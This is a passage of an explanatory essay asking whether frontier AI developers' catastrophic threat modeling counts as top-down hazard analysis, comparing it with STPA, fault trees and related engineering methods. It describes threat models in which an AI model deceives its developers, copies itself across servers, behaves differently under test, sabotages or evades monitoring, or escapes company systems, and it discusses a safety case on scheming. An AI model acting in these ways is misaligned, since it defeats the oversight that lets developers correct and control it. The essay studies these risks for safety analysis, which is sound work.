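# Is catastrophic threat modeling a form of top-down hazard analysis?

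## The question and the two practices it compares

Catastrophic threat modeling is a way of judging how dangerous an advanced AI system could be. Analysts name a large-scale harm, such as an attack that kills thousands of people, describe how someone or something could cause it, and identify the AI capabilities this would require. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use the results to decide what to test a model for and when to withhold it. Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use an older practice, hazard analysis, and some of its methods also start from the harm and reason back to its causes. The two practices are clearly similar, but it is harder to determine how deep the similarity goes.

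### Hazard analysis and STPA

Engineers carry out a hazard analysis while they can still change a system, to find out how it could do harm. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) place this analysis in a usual sequence of work in which engineers define the scope of the system and its context, identify the hazards, assess and control their risks, decide how much risk to accept, and document all of it.

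Two definitions of "hazard" are in use. The international standards body ISO defines it as any potential source of harm, so a tank of chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard is a system state or set of conditions that leads to a loss under worst-case surroundings. A loss occurs when something stakeholders value is harmed in a way they find unacceptable. At a plant that stores chlorine, the hazard would be the plant releasing the gas, and the wind and the nearby town would be part of the surroundings.

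The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed in 1999, shows why engineers cannot look only for parts that might break. During descent, the probe's legs unfolded on schedule, and the movement caused sensors in the feet to send a brief signal. The onboard software interpreted the signal as a landing and switched off the descent engines. The probe was still 40 meters above the surface (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). It hit the ground at about 80 kilometers an hour, although every component had performed exactly as designed (Thomas, 2024, *STPA Introduction*).

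STPA is a hazard analysis method that covers accidents of this sort as well as those caused by broken parts. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in their 2018 handbook. It draws on systems theory and treats safety as a property of the whole system, because safety depends on how the parts interact. An accident is then a failure of control, meaning that someone or something failed to keep the system within safe limits. The handbook describes the accident model behind STPA as working "top-down rather than bottom up". The method has four steps: define the purpose of the analysis (the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them), model the control structure (who or what controls what), identify unsafe control actions (commands that lead to a hazard), and identify loss scenarios (the reasons such commands occur, or safe ones fail). Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for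 Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that the method is widely used in aviation, aerospace, the car industry, rail and defense. Mylius also cites a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and safety cases

AI developers describe their own approach in safety frameworks, published policies that state which severe risks a company tracks and what it will do about them. The research organization METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first frameworks appeared that autumn. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. Twelve had done so by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large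 frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, levels of capability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards or holding a model back. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic's late-2025 policy, since revised, set one at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

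A threshold of this kind is defined by what a model can do rather than by how likely anyone is to come to harm. In American aviation, by contrast, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws this comparison and concludes that frontier developers use capability as a proxy for risk. The proxy is only as good as the reasoning that connects capability to harm, which in frontier AI is the threat model.

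Developers have also begun to borrow the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry has had safety cases since 1965, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now mention them in their frameworks. Unlike a framework, which covers a whole company, a safety case covers one system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an imaginary model. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million, and the argument is that the model lacks the capabilities to cause one. The first item of evidence is a report on how the developer identified the risks, and evaluation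 results are also included. The sketch is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues do not say that a real case built this way would hold up.

### Two meanings of "threat modeling"

In cybersecurity, threat modeling means examining a system that one wants to protect. *AI Risk Assessment via Threat Modelling* (2026), a blog post, gives the textbook definition of it as a structured and proactive process for identifying threats to a system and its vulnerabilities. Security engineers use standard aids such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack. When they apply threat modeling to AI, they treat the AI system as the target. For example, an attacker might poison its training data or trick a customer-service bot into handing over other customers' records.

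Frontier AI developers use the term "threat modeling" differently. They treat society as the target and the AI system as the weapon, the accomplice or the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes threat modeling as a process for anticipating how various actors might use frontier AI to achieve harmful outcomes, and for mapping the paths to those outcomes. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR similarly uses "threat model" to mean a plausible pathway through which a frontier system may lead to catastrophic harm.

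The shared name has caused trouble. The security author Adam Shostack complains, in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, of "an inordinate amount of confusion around threat modeling and AI". The Frontier Model Forum says that developers adapted their version from cybersecurity and national security. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, instead trace cybersecurity threat modeling and catastrophic AI risk analysis to separate traditions. They place STRIDE and related methods in the first, and find the roots of the second in philosophical and technical writing about advanced AI. They also say the cybersecurity methods lack the causal structure needed to trace how a particular AI capability enables a particular attack. Both accounts can be true, because developers seem to have adopted the name and the habit of thinking about adversaries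 more than the procedures.

The two meanings overlap in one case, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Theft is an ordinary security threat to the developer, and it is also a step toward catastrophe because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include measures against it.

A smaller disagreement is over whether a threat requires an adversary. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats threat modeling as the branch of risk modeling that usually involves an adversary who intends harm, but notes that some sources, including the American standards institute NIST, use the term more widely. The wider use fits what frontier developers do. Several of them have threat models in which an AI system deceives its developers or copies itself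 across servers, with no human attacker involved.

### The question, with an example of each practice

Meta's safety framework, as quoted by METR, includes a short example of catastrophic threat modeling. One catastrophic outcome it lists is the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. The framework then describes a path to that outcome, called a threat scenario, in which small cells of such people acquire enough scientific and practical ability to carry out complex chemical and biological work. According to passages of the framework reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta next identifies the enabling capabilities, which are the model abilities without which the scenario would fail or be much harder, and tests its model for them. The ability to coach a beginner through laboratory work would be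 an obvious candidate. Meta commits to stopping development if a model would uniquely enable such a scenario and the company cannot reduce the danger.

An STPA of air travel might also begin with loss of life. One hazard that can lead to it, from the list in Leveson and Thomas, is that aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight. The analysts restate this hazard as a constraint that aircraft must keep the minimum distance. They then draw the control structure that is supposed to enforce the constraint, from air traffic controllers down to pilots and autopilots. They search it for commands that could bring two aircraft too close, such as an instruction to climb that comes a minute late. Finally, they work out why a controller might give that instruction late.

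Both analyses start from deaths and work backward. Meta's analysts stop at something a model can do, while the STPA analysts diagram the whole system and trace the deaths to a command that goes wrong within it, and to the reasons it goes wrong.

This difference has three possible interpretations. Catastrophic threat modeling may already be top-down hazard analysis, applied to AI under another name. It may only resemble top-down hazard analysis, sharing its starting point but lacking the procedures that make it trustworthy. Or it may complete only the first step of such an analysis, which is to list the dangers.

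Each of these views has some support in the literature. Feakins and colleagues, who write from the standpoint of safety assurance and are critical of much of AI researchers' work on safety cases, still find that "threat model" appears to correspond to the ISO term "hazardous event", an event that can cause harm. This matches a threat model with one entry in a hazard analysis, not with the whole analysis. Mylius finds no systematic method of hazard identification in the developers' frameworks, only workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but also writes that threat modeling "can be used to generate the list of hazards" from which an STPA proceeds. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer that uses coding agents in-house. They recommend systems-level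 hazard analysis as a complement to model evaluations, which implies that current practice does not already include it.

### Why the answer matters

A safety case can be no more thorough than the analysis used to choose which dangers it covers. Even if a developer proves that a model cannot help build a biological weapon, the model may still pose a danger that nobody listed. Mylius argues that without a systematic method of identifying hazards, developers cannot have high assurance that they have found every significant risk.

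The question matters to regulators too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues observe, does not define them. If catastrophic threat modeling is a full hazard analysis, developers who do it can fairly claim to be doing what safety-critical industries do, but if it is the first step of one, most of the work remains.

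One published safety case has already run into this problem. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and their tests indicated that Gemini did not have both. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clarity, but many of their objections concerned its foundations. DeepMind's framework sorts dangers into misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, which leaves out combinations of these, ordinary mistakes, and harms that arise among several AI systems. The reviewers could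 not tell whether some of these dangers were in scope. A hazard analysis might have made this clear, but DeepMind had not published one with the case.

The weakest premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" to support this premise, but the reviewers found no formal threat modeling in the paper, only a short analogy with human employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The Knight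 Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents, so they are not evidence of how a scheming model would behave. But the CrowdStrike outage meets the threshold, and it required no stealth, only one change that passed through ordinary controls. That one case is enough to refute the premise, and better tests for stealth would not have fixed it.

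## What makes a hazard analysis top-down

Safety engineers call a hazard analysis top-down when the analysts start with an unwanted outcome and search for its causes. In a bottom-up analysis, they start with a single part or an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and work out the consequences. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls these approaches "deductive" and "inductive", and compares the deductive analyst to Sherlock Holmes reconstructing the events that led to a crime.

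A top-down analysis works backward from a given outcome to how it could come about. It does not show which other outcomes are possible, as working forward would, so it depends on somebody having named the right outcomes beforehand. For example, engineers who ask only how a plant could release chlorine will not learn that it could also catch fire.

### Where the common methods stand

The fault tree is the classic top-down method. Bell Laboratories developed it in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, when engineers had no way to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accidental launch. An analyst writes the unwanted event at the top of a diagram, splits it into the events that would cause it, and then splits those in turn. The analyst marks each split AND if all the lower events must happen, or OR if one is enough.

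*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces a tree from the original study, for a hot water tank that bursts. The tank bursts if the relief valve fails to lift AND the gas stays on. The gas stays on if the temperature device fails to trigger the controller, OR the controller fails to work the gas valve, OR the gas valve fails to close. Any one of these three failures, combined with the relief valve's failure, is therefore enough to burst the tank. Engineers call these three smallest sufficient combinations minimal cut sets. The relief valve is in all three, so it deserves attention first.

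A fishbone diagram also works backward from an event to its causes. The analyst draws the event as the head of a fish and the possible causes as its bones. The diagram has no ANDs or ORs, so it shows the causes people thought of but not which combinations would be enough to produce the event. Ziosi and colleagues relay an assessment that, for frontier AI, the method helps where uncertainty is high but is poorly suited to non-linear interactions, such as competition between developers.

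Event trees run forward from an initial event to its possible outcomes. For a nuclear reactor, the analyst might suppose that the plant loses its outside power supply, then list the barriers that should prevent disaster in the order they would act, from the diesel generators to the containment building. The tree forks at each barrier according to whether it works or fails, and the branches end in outcomes ranging from a safe shutdown to a melted core that releases radiation. According to Thomas, analysts devised event trees for an American study of reactor safety after they found that a full fault tree would be impractically large. Jackson and colleagues note that this study, published in 1975, was also the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. The two work well together because analysts can lay out the possible sequences in an event tree and then use fault trees to find why each barrier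 might fail.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts at a lower level, with analysts listing each part, the ways it can fail, and how each failure would affect the system. NASA gives the example of two amplifiers connected in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If one fails by breaking the circuit, the other keeps working, but if either shorts out, the whole system fails. An analyst who assumes that any amplifier failure causes a system failure gets a system failure probability of 2 in 1,000. Separating the failures by type lowers the estimate to 2 in 10,000, because about nine in ten only break the circuit.

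Ziosi and colleagues group FMEA with fishbone diagrams as a backward method, whereas NASA and Thomas both call it bottom-up. In an FMEA, analysts start from a part and learn only later whether its failure causes any harm. FMEA can be mistaken for a backward method because its worksheet often has a column for the causes of each failure, and filling it in means looking backward. Thomas considers starting from parts a weakness when the goal is safety, because analysts put as much effort into harmless failures as into dangerous ones.

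STPA starts from losses and hazards, and MIT slides on the method (2024) call it "backward analysis" because it identifies only hazardous scenarios. But analysts work forward to find unsafe control actions, taking each command in turn and asking whether a hazard would follow if it went wrong. Some newer methods explicitly work in both directions. In the AI risk assessment framework that Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts trace paths forward from a system's characteristics to harms in society, and also backward from the harms. "Top-down" therefore describes where an analysis begins and what guides it, but not necessarily every step.

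### A fault tree for an AI-assisted blackout

Suppose a company runs an AI model on its own servers, and a group of attackers wants the model's help to black out a region for weeks. The top event is a long power outage caused by an attack that the model helped with. The numbers below are invented probabilities for one such attempt.

- **Long outage caused by an attack in which the model helped** (AND)
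  - The attackers get the model's help (OR)
    - They defeat the safeguards on the hosted model: 0.1
    - They run the model from stolen weights: 0.02
  - They gain access to the grid's control systems: 0.05
  - The grid's protection fails: 0.2

The attackers go without help only if both routes fail. If the routes are independent, the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, so the probability that they get help is 1 − 0.882 = 0.118. (Adding 0.1 and 0.02 would give 0.12, which counts the cases where both routes work twice.) The AND at the top multiplies the three branches:

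0.118 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00118

That is a little over one chance in a thousand. The tree also shows where extra protection would reduce the risk most. Perfect safeguards on the hosted model would leave stolen weights as the only route and cut the probability by 83 percent, to 0.0002, while perfect security for the weights would cut it by only 15 percent, to 0.001. NASA ranks such comparisons among the most useful results of a fault tree, and quantified AI risk models apply similar reasoning to much longer paths.

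The multiplication assumes, however, that gaining access to the grid has no bearing on whether its protection fails. Suppose instead that one administrator's password opens both the control systems and the settings of the protective equipment. Attackers who have the password can get in and then switch the protection off. If the protection fails with probability 0.6 once they have access, the calculation becomes:

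0.118 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.00354

The danger has tripled, even though every number in the first tree could have been correct. If the protection failed in about 18 percent of cases without an intruder and 60 percent of cases with one, it could still fail 20 percent of the time overall, so an engineer who checked only its overall record would find nothing wrong.

Shared causes like this do occur. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for clearing battery smoke, but the malfunction also shut down that system's power unit, so the smoke stayed inside.

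Both versions of the blackout tree are equally top-down, because the analyst starts from the same outage and works down through the same branches. The answers differ only because the two versions assume different relationships between the causes. A method's direction of search is therefore separate from its theory of causation, meaning what it counts as a cause and how it lets causes combine, and the five methods differ on both.

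| Method | Analysts start from | Direction | How accidents come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Backward | Events combine through AND and OR |
| Fishbone diagram | One unwanted event | Backward | Several causes contribute |
| Event tree | An initiating event | Forward | Barriers fail in sequence |
| FMEA | A part and its ways of failing | Forward | A single part fails |
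| STPA | Losses and hazards | Mainly backward | Something fails to keep the system within safe limits |

NASA classes both fault trees and event trees as "failure-based", although they run in opposite directions. STPA runs in much the same direction as a fault tree but treats causes differently. An STPA of the blackout would study whoever and whatever controls the grid and the model, whereas the fault tree combines four events.

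### The objection to chains of events

Leveson and Thomas object to treating an accident as a chain of events, each the direct result of the one before, but they don't object to searching backward. In their example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank ruptures under pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers who think of accidents this way try to make each event less likely or to put a barrier between one event and the next. In their view, joining events with AND and OR still treats an accident as a chain, because a tree is only a compact way to write several chains.

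They argue that this approach works when the parts behave the same in the system as they do alone, when each event is independent of all but its immediate neighbors, and when no feedback loops connect the parts or events. Simple electromechanical equipment roughly meets these conditions. Systems with a lot of software often do not, and their parts can together cause an accident even when each works as designed.

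The Mars Polar Lander is one of their cases. The false signal from its unfolding legs was normal, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software was not supposed to be running at that point, but its engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which investigated the loss, found that the software was not required to clear such signals before using the sensors to determine whether the probe had landed. A test of the whole lander might have exposed the problem, but a design error left the sensors miswired during the test, and nobody repeated it with the right wiring.

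Thomas Young, who led the team, told Spaceflight Now that the legs had unfolded at an altitude of about 4.8 kilometers. The false signal therefore stayed in the software for almost all of the remaining descent before it shut off the engines. This account is well supported, but it is an inference because the probe sent back no data as it came down. The announcement of the findings carried by SpaceNews describes the early shutdown as only the most probable cause.

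A chemical plant explosion supports the objection more strongly. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, blew up as operators restarted it after maintenance. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, draws on the official investigation to show how the safety equipment contributed. The operators were warming the reactor with a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Early tests had supported this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had tested it again. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. Every protective device worked as designed, and nothing broke until the reactor and an attached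 vessel burst.

Thomas also argues that engineers should look for flawed requirements instead of estimating how likely they are. Engineers can measure how fast metal wears out, but a requirement is either flawed or sound from the first day, so in Thomas's view a probability between zero and one shows only that nobody has checked. Looking for the flaw is good advice for people who are still designing a system. But someone who must decide today whether to launch a probe or release an AI model has to act before every flaw has been found, and a rough probability can express how much doubt remains.

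### What defenders of fault trees reply

Fault-tree analysts can answer that the method is not limited to broken parts. NASA allows a tree to include human errors, software errors and "any other pertinent events". Ericson (1999), in slides promoting the method, lists among its strengths that it combines hardware, software, environment and human interaction, and that it follows paths across system boundaries. An analyst could easily draw the Mars Polar Lander's crash as a fault tree in which the engines stop early if the unfolding legs produce a signal AND the software keeps it. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, treats early engine shutdown as one of many potential failure modes, along with a parachute that fails to open and legs that fail to deploy.

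They also reply that fault trees can account for shared causes. NASA's handbook tells analysts to be suspicious of any cut set made up of identical parts, such as several valves of one model, because a single manufacturing defect could disable them all. When NASA's analysts calculate the probability of a sequence of events, they make each step conditional on the steps before it, as in the second version of the blackout calculation. The error in the first version comes from a careless assumption that the fault tree does not require.

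These replies show that a fault tree can hold almost any cause, but not that building one would lead anybody to the cause in time. JPL's board drew up its list after the crash, when it had strong reasons to look at the software. Before launch, an analyst would have had to think of the leg signal unprompted. According to the MIT slides, the difficulty is that a fault tree is the result of an analysis and not a model of the system. Thomas similarly complains that analysts do the real work in their heads and use the tree to write it down. Thomas adds that they often leave software out or give it a single box marked "software failure" that nobody breaks down further.

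In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a mailing list of safety specialists, Ladkin (2014) takes a position between the two camps. Ladkin agrees that the traditional methods miss dangers. For instance, they did not catch the software error that made a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitch in 2005 without a command from its pilots, and Ladkin thinks they never could have. But Ladkin doubts that engineers need a new model of accidents, and would rather add reliable self-checks to the methods they already know.

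Ladkin's evidence is a textbook example, a pressure tank that ruptures. Ladkin's group first analyzed the causes in the tank's control loops, then converted the result into a fault tree by a fixed procedure. By Ladkin's account, the tree was more complete than both the original handbook's and one that Leveson had published. The example gives each side some support, because a fault tree could represent everything the group found, but they found it by studying how the tank was controlled, much as an STPA analyst would.

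Direct comparisons of the methods have produced conflicting results. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the scenarios that the others did and many more. Sulaman (2017) reports that STPA and FMEA gave similar results when applied to the same forward collision avoidance system. Ladkin mentions that another researcher applied a different method to an example from Leveson's book and found problems that STPA had missed.

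Leveson now concedes that very few scientific studies compare STPA with HAZOP, a method in which a team works through a design and asks what would happen if, say, there were no flow or too much. Leveson writes that the published comparisons have often used inexperienced STPA teams and very simple systems, and considers the best of them to be one about a fertilizer plant. An expert HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions before the plant opened, but missed a flaw in the valve logic that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, which knew nothing of the fire, found the flaw in less than half the time. The result is impressive, but it comes from one system at one plant, and the study compared STPA with HAZOP, not with fault tree analysis.

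### STPA-Sec and the place of the attacker

An accident chain begins with a fault or, in security, usually with an attacker. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) proposed STPA-Sec, a version of STPA that focuses instead on the wider structure that let the system enter the vulnerable state a threat exploits. Its first three steps are the same as in STPA for safety. Analysts consider attackers only in the fourth step, when they look for deliberate as well as accidental causes of an unsafe command.

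An example from the power grid shows the appeal of this order. An operator might disconnect a healthy substation because a broken sensor, or an intruder who faked the sensor's reading, made it look overloaded. The neighborhood loses power in either case, and a second, independent sensor could prevent the outage in both. Analysts who started with a list of likely intruders might miss the broken sensor, or an intruder who was not on the list.

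Defenders also know their own system far better than they know their enemies, and they can change that system. They can list unacceptable losses on one page, but they could never finish listing possible attackers and methods. Leveson's 2026 paper restates the principle for STPA in general, saying that the method does not distinguish intentional from unintentional causes because it aims to remove any scenario that ends in a loss.

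Intent matters more when the analysts choose safeguards. Unlike a sensor that breaks at random, an intruder picks the worst moment and may fake the second reading as well. A safeguard that is sufficient against accidents can therefore be useless against someone who knows it is there. STPA-Sec can accommodate this because it considers attackers later in the analysis, but the analysts still need to know something about what attackers can do.

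Catastrophic threat modeling shares the starting point of STPA-Sec and then turns to the attacker much sooner, as Meta's weapons scenario does.

### A family of methods

Catastrophic threat modeling fits the definition of a top-down method, but so do fault trees, fishbone diagrams and STPA. These methods share a starting point but rest on different accounts of what causes harm. Leveson and Thomas, for example, promote STPA because they find the fault tree's account of accidents too narrow. A method can therefore be top-down without resembling STPA in any other way.

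The top-down label also doesn't establish that the work is a hazard analysis. Ericson, who admires fault trees, calls it a common misconception that they are a hazard analysis and classes them as root-cause analysis. A fault tree explains an event that someone has already chosen. If threat modeling is more like STPA than a fault tree is, the similarity must lie in what analysts do after they name the catastrophe.

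## How developers reason from catastrophes back to capabilities

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its *Frontier AI Framework* in April 2026, gives an unusually clear account of what a developer does after it names a catastrophe. Meta calls the method "outcomes-led". Analysts choose the catastrophes they must prevent, work out how each could happen, write threat scenarios, identify the capabilities those scenarios require, and set thresholds and tests for those capabilities. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the same elements but do not all start at the same point.

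### Choosing the catastrophes

At Meta, company staff and, where relevant, outside experts meet in workshops to propose catastrophic outcomes and ways they might happen. To enter the framework, an outcome has to pass four filters:

- Plausible: analysts can identify a causal path to the outcome and describe at least one scenario along it that they can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
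- Net new: nobody could bring the outcome about today, as described, without general-purpose AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the effects at once, or would have no feasible way to undo them.

Meta deals with harms that unfold gradually, or that people could partly repair, through its other safety processes.

The net-new filter affects how Meta words its outcomes. "As described" covers the scale of the harm, who causes it and what it costs them. States have had chemical weapons for more than a century, so a chemical attack is not new, but an attack by a few people with little training might be. Meta's outcome is therefore the spread of such weapons to people of low or moderate skill. An STPA analyst would simply list deaths. By including the attacker in the outcome, Meta's analysts have already done part of the reasoning from the harm back to the model.

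The plausibility filter also excludes any harm that nobody knows how to simulate, however plausible. Meta keeps a separate list of dangers that may be catastrophic but that it can't yet measure well, such as an AI system that directs swarms of drones to injure people. That list also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, though Meta adds that an attacker's main obstacle there is getting the materials, which a model cannot supply. A company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to want outcomes it can test for, but the filter means that Meta's main list partly reflects what can currently be tested.

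The current framework has eight outcomes: three in cybersecurity, three involving chemical and biological weapons, and two under loss of control. Not all of them fit the filters neatly. One cyber outcome is large-scale fraud, including scams in which criminals win a victim's trust over weeks or months before taking the money. These losses build up slowly, so the outcome presumably qualifies because stolen money is so hard to recover.

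### From an outcome to its enabling capabilities

One of Meta's cyber outcomes is an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and that AI has made much easier or cheaper to carry out. In the threat scenario for this outcome, attackers break into a target with security typical of its kind, such as a company's network. They find sensitive data, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine, then demand a ransom or steal the company's most valuable intellectual property. The attack takes far less money or time than it would without frontier AI.

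Meta then gives examples of capabilities that would enable this scenario. A model might run a whole intrusion without setting off alarms, write personalized phishing messages on a massive scale, create malware that evades common detection tools, or map a complex network much faster than a professional could.

The weapons scenarios involve more ordinary capabilities. For the spread of known weapons to less skilled people, Meta lists two that a good chemistry tutor also has: graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry, and the ability to summarize technical material for a non-expert. The Frontier Model Forum considers this overlap between useful and dangerous capabilities one of the particular difficulties of frontier AI, since the research skills that speed up drug discovery could also make a biological weapon easier to develop.

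Meta defines an enabling capability as one that is essential to a scenario, so if a model lacks one, the scenario fails and the testers can stop. The scenario may still fail even if the model has the capability, because the attackers also need materials, money and time. By contrast, the causes in a minimal cut set of a fault tree are together enough to produce the unwanted event.

Meta's published tables also lack the AND and OR gates of a fault tree. They list four capabilities for the network attack but don't show whether a model would need all four or only one, which makes them more like a fishbone diagram. One of the harder tests is whether a model can automate any single step that currently limits attackers, which suggests that one capability may be enough.

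Meta's analysts have probably settled such questions internally. The company says it leaves out the full details of the steps, tasks and enabling capabilities while it works out how to balance transparency against security. Although withholding instructions for a biological attack is sensible, the omission means outsiders can see where the argument starts and ends but little of the reasoning in between.

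### Setting thresholds and building tests

Meta assigns each frontier model one of three risk levels, based on what the model could do before Meta adds safeguards. A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario, and "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one. It is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if its release would uniquely enable one and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, and "uniquely enables" a scenario if it is the essential controlling factor.

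Before April 2026, Meta's main standard was "uniquely enable." The new standard is easier to meet, so more models should be rated above the moderate level. Meta also softened the labels for its responses, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" for critical models and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high ones. For critical models, Meta's commitments changed less than the labels. It had promised to stop only if it could not reduce the risk, and it may now continue only after safeguards have reduced the risk to the moderate level.

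For the cyber scenarios, testers begin with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. They give the model ten attempts at each and count the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that scores below 75 percent in every category stays at the moderate level. The test is sensitive because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeded on only 13 percent of them would still reach the cutoff (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

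A model that reaches 75 percent in any category is provisionally rated high risk, and Meta holds back its deployment until testers have run harder challenges on the model. In one of these, the model must break into a corporate-scale network with several machines and standard defenses. A model that completes even one such challenge from start to finish without triggering an alert is rated high risk. Testers can clear a model early with the simpler tests because these measure skills that the harder challenges require. A model that cannot break into one weakly defended machine is unlikely to get through a well-defended network.

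This reasoning holds only if the testers see everything the model can do. Meta therefore tests versions without safeguards and gives them suitable tools. If it plans to release a model's weights, it also trains the model further in the dangerous subject, since an attacker could do the same.

The connection between catastrophe and threshold is weaker for safeguards. Meta's illustrative standard for releasing a model above the moderate level is that it should refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of requests in a test on biological weapons, or 40 percent when testers use standard tricks to get around the safeguards. Meta says it may raise the threshold where a model or its release could pose more danger, but its framework does not derive either number from the outcome the safeguards are meant to prevent.

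Each step of the procedure leaves a written result, though Meta publishes only some of them.

| Step | What it leaves behind at Meta |
|---|---|
| Choose catastrophic outcomes | Eight outcomes and the four filters, in the framework |
| Map causal paths | Detailed steps and tasks, unpublished |
| Write threat scenarios | Twelve short scenarios, in the framework |
| Find enabling capabilities | Published examples; the full details stay internal |
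| Set thresholds | A table of three risk levels and some example cutoffs |
| Build and run tests | Test results and the reasons for release, in a preparedness report |

Meta promises a preparedness report for each frontier release and a separate report on the risks of models it uses internally. It gives the authorities a summary of the second report where appropriate. Meta announced a report for its model Muse Spark in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Testers had concluded that the model lacked the autonomy needed to pose a loss-of-control risk.

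Analysts design the tests by reasoning backward from the catastrophe, but testers work forward from the model, finding out what it can do and then judging how much that would contribute to each scenario. Meta also runs new threat-modeling exercises when a model gains unfamiliar capabilities, in case those create dangers nobody had listed.

### When the harm is hard to name

For loss of control, Meta starts from failures of control mechanisms rather than from catastrophes. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system with potentially large real-world effects, and having no practical way to regain that ability. Meta's analysts decided against listing the harms that might follow because many are impossible to foresee. They made the control failures the outcomes instead, having found that many different paths to disaster involve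 the failure of the same few mechanisms.

The framework currently covers the loss of two abilities: evaluating a model's safety before release and monitoring it in operation. In one scenario, evaluation fails because AI speeds up AI development so much that new capabilities appear faster than the company can test for them. In another, it fails because a model behaves differently in tests than in use. In two further scenarios, a model sabotages monitoring directly or evades it by adapting its behavior.

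None of these is a catastrophe in itself. A company can lose the ability to monitor a model, for example, before anyone is harmed. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, because it considers it unrealistic that an AI system outside human control would always perform as intended. Although Meta is the developer most committed to starting from outcomes, it could not do so here because it was unable to describe the harm. Its analysis starts instead from a dangerous condition, which is closer to an STPA hazard than anything in the weapons scenarios.

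In a weapons scenario, testers can concentrate on what the model can do, because a human attacker supplies the intention to do harm. Without a human attacker, they also need to know what the model tends to do. Meta therefore measures tendencies such as deception as well as capabilities such as completing two-hour software tasks without help. It is still researching two other failures, in which people lose the capacity to oversee AI decisions or a model escapes the company's systems.

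### Where other developers begin

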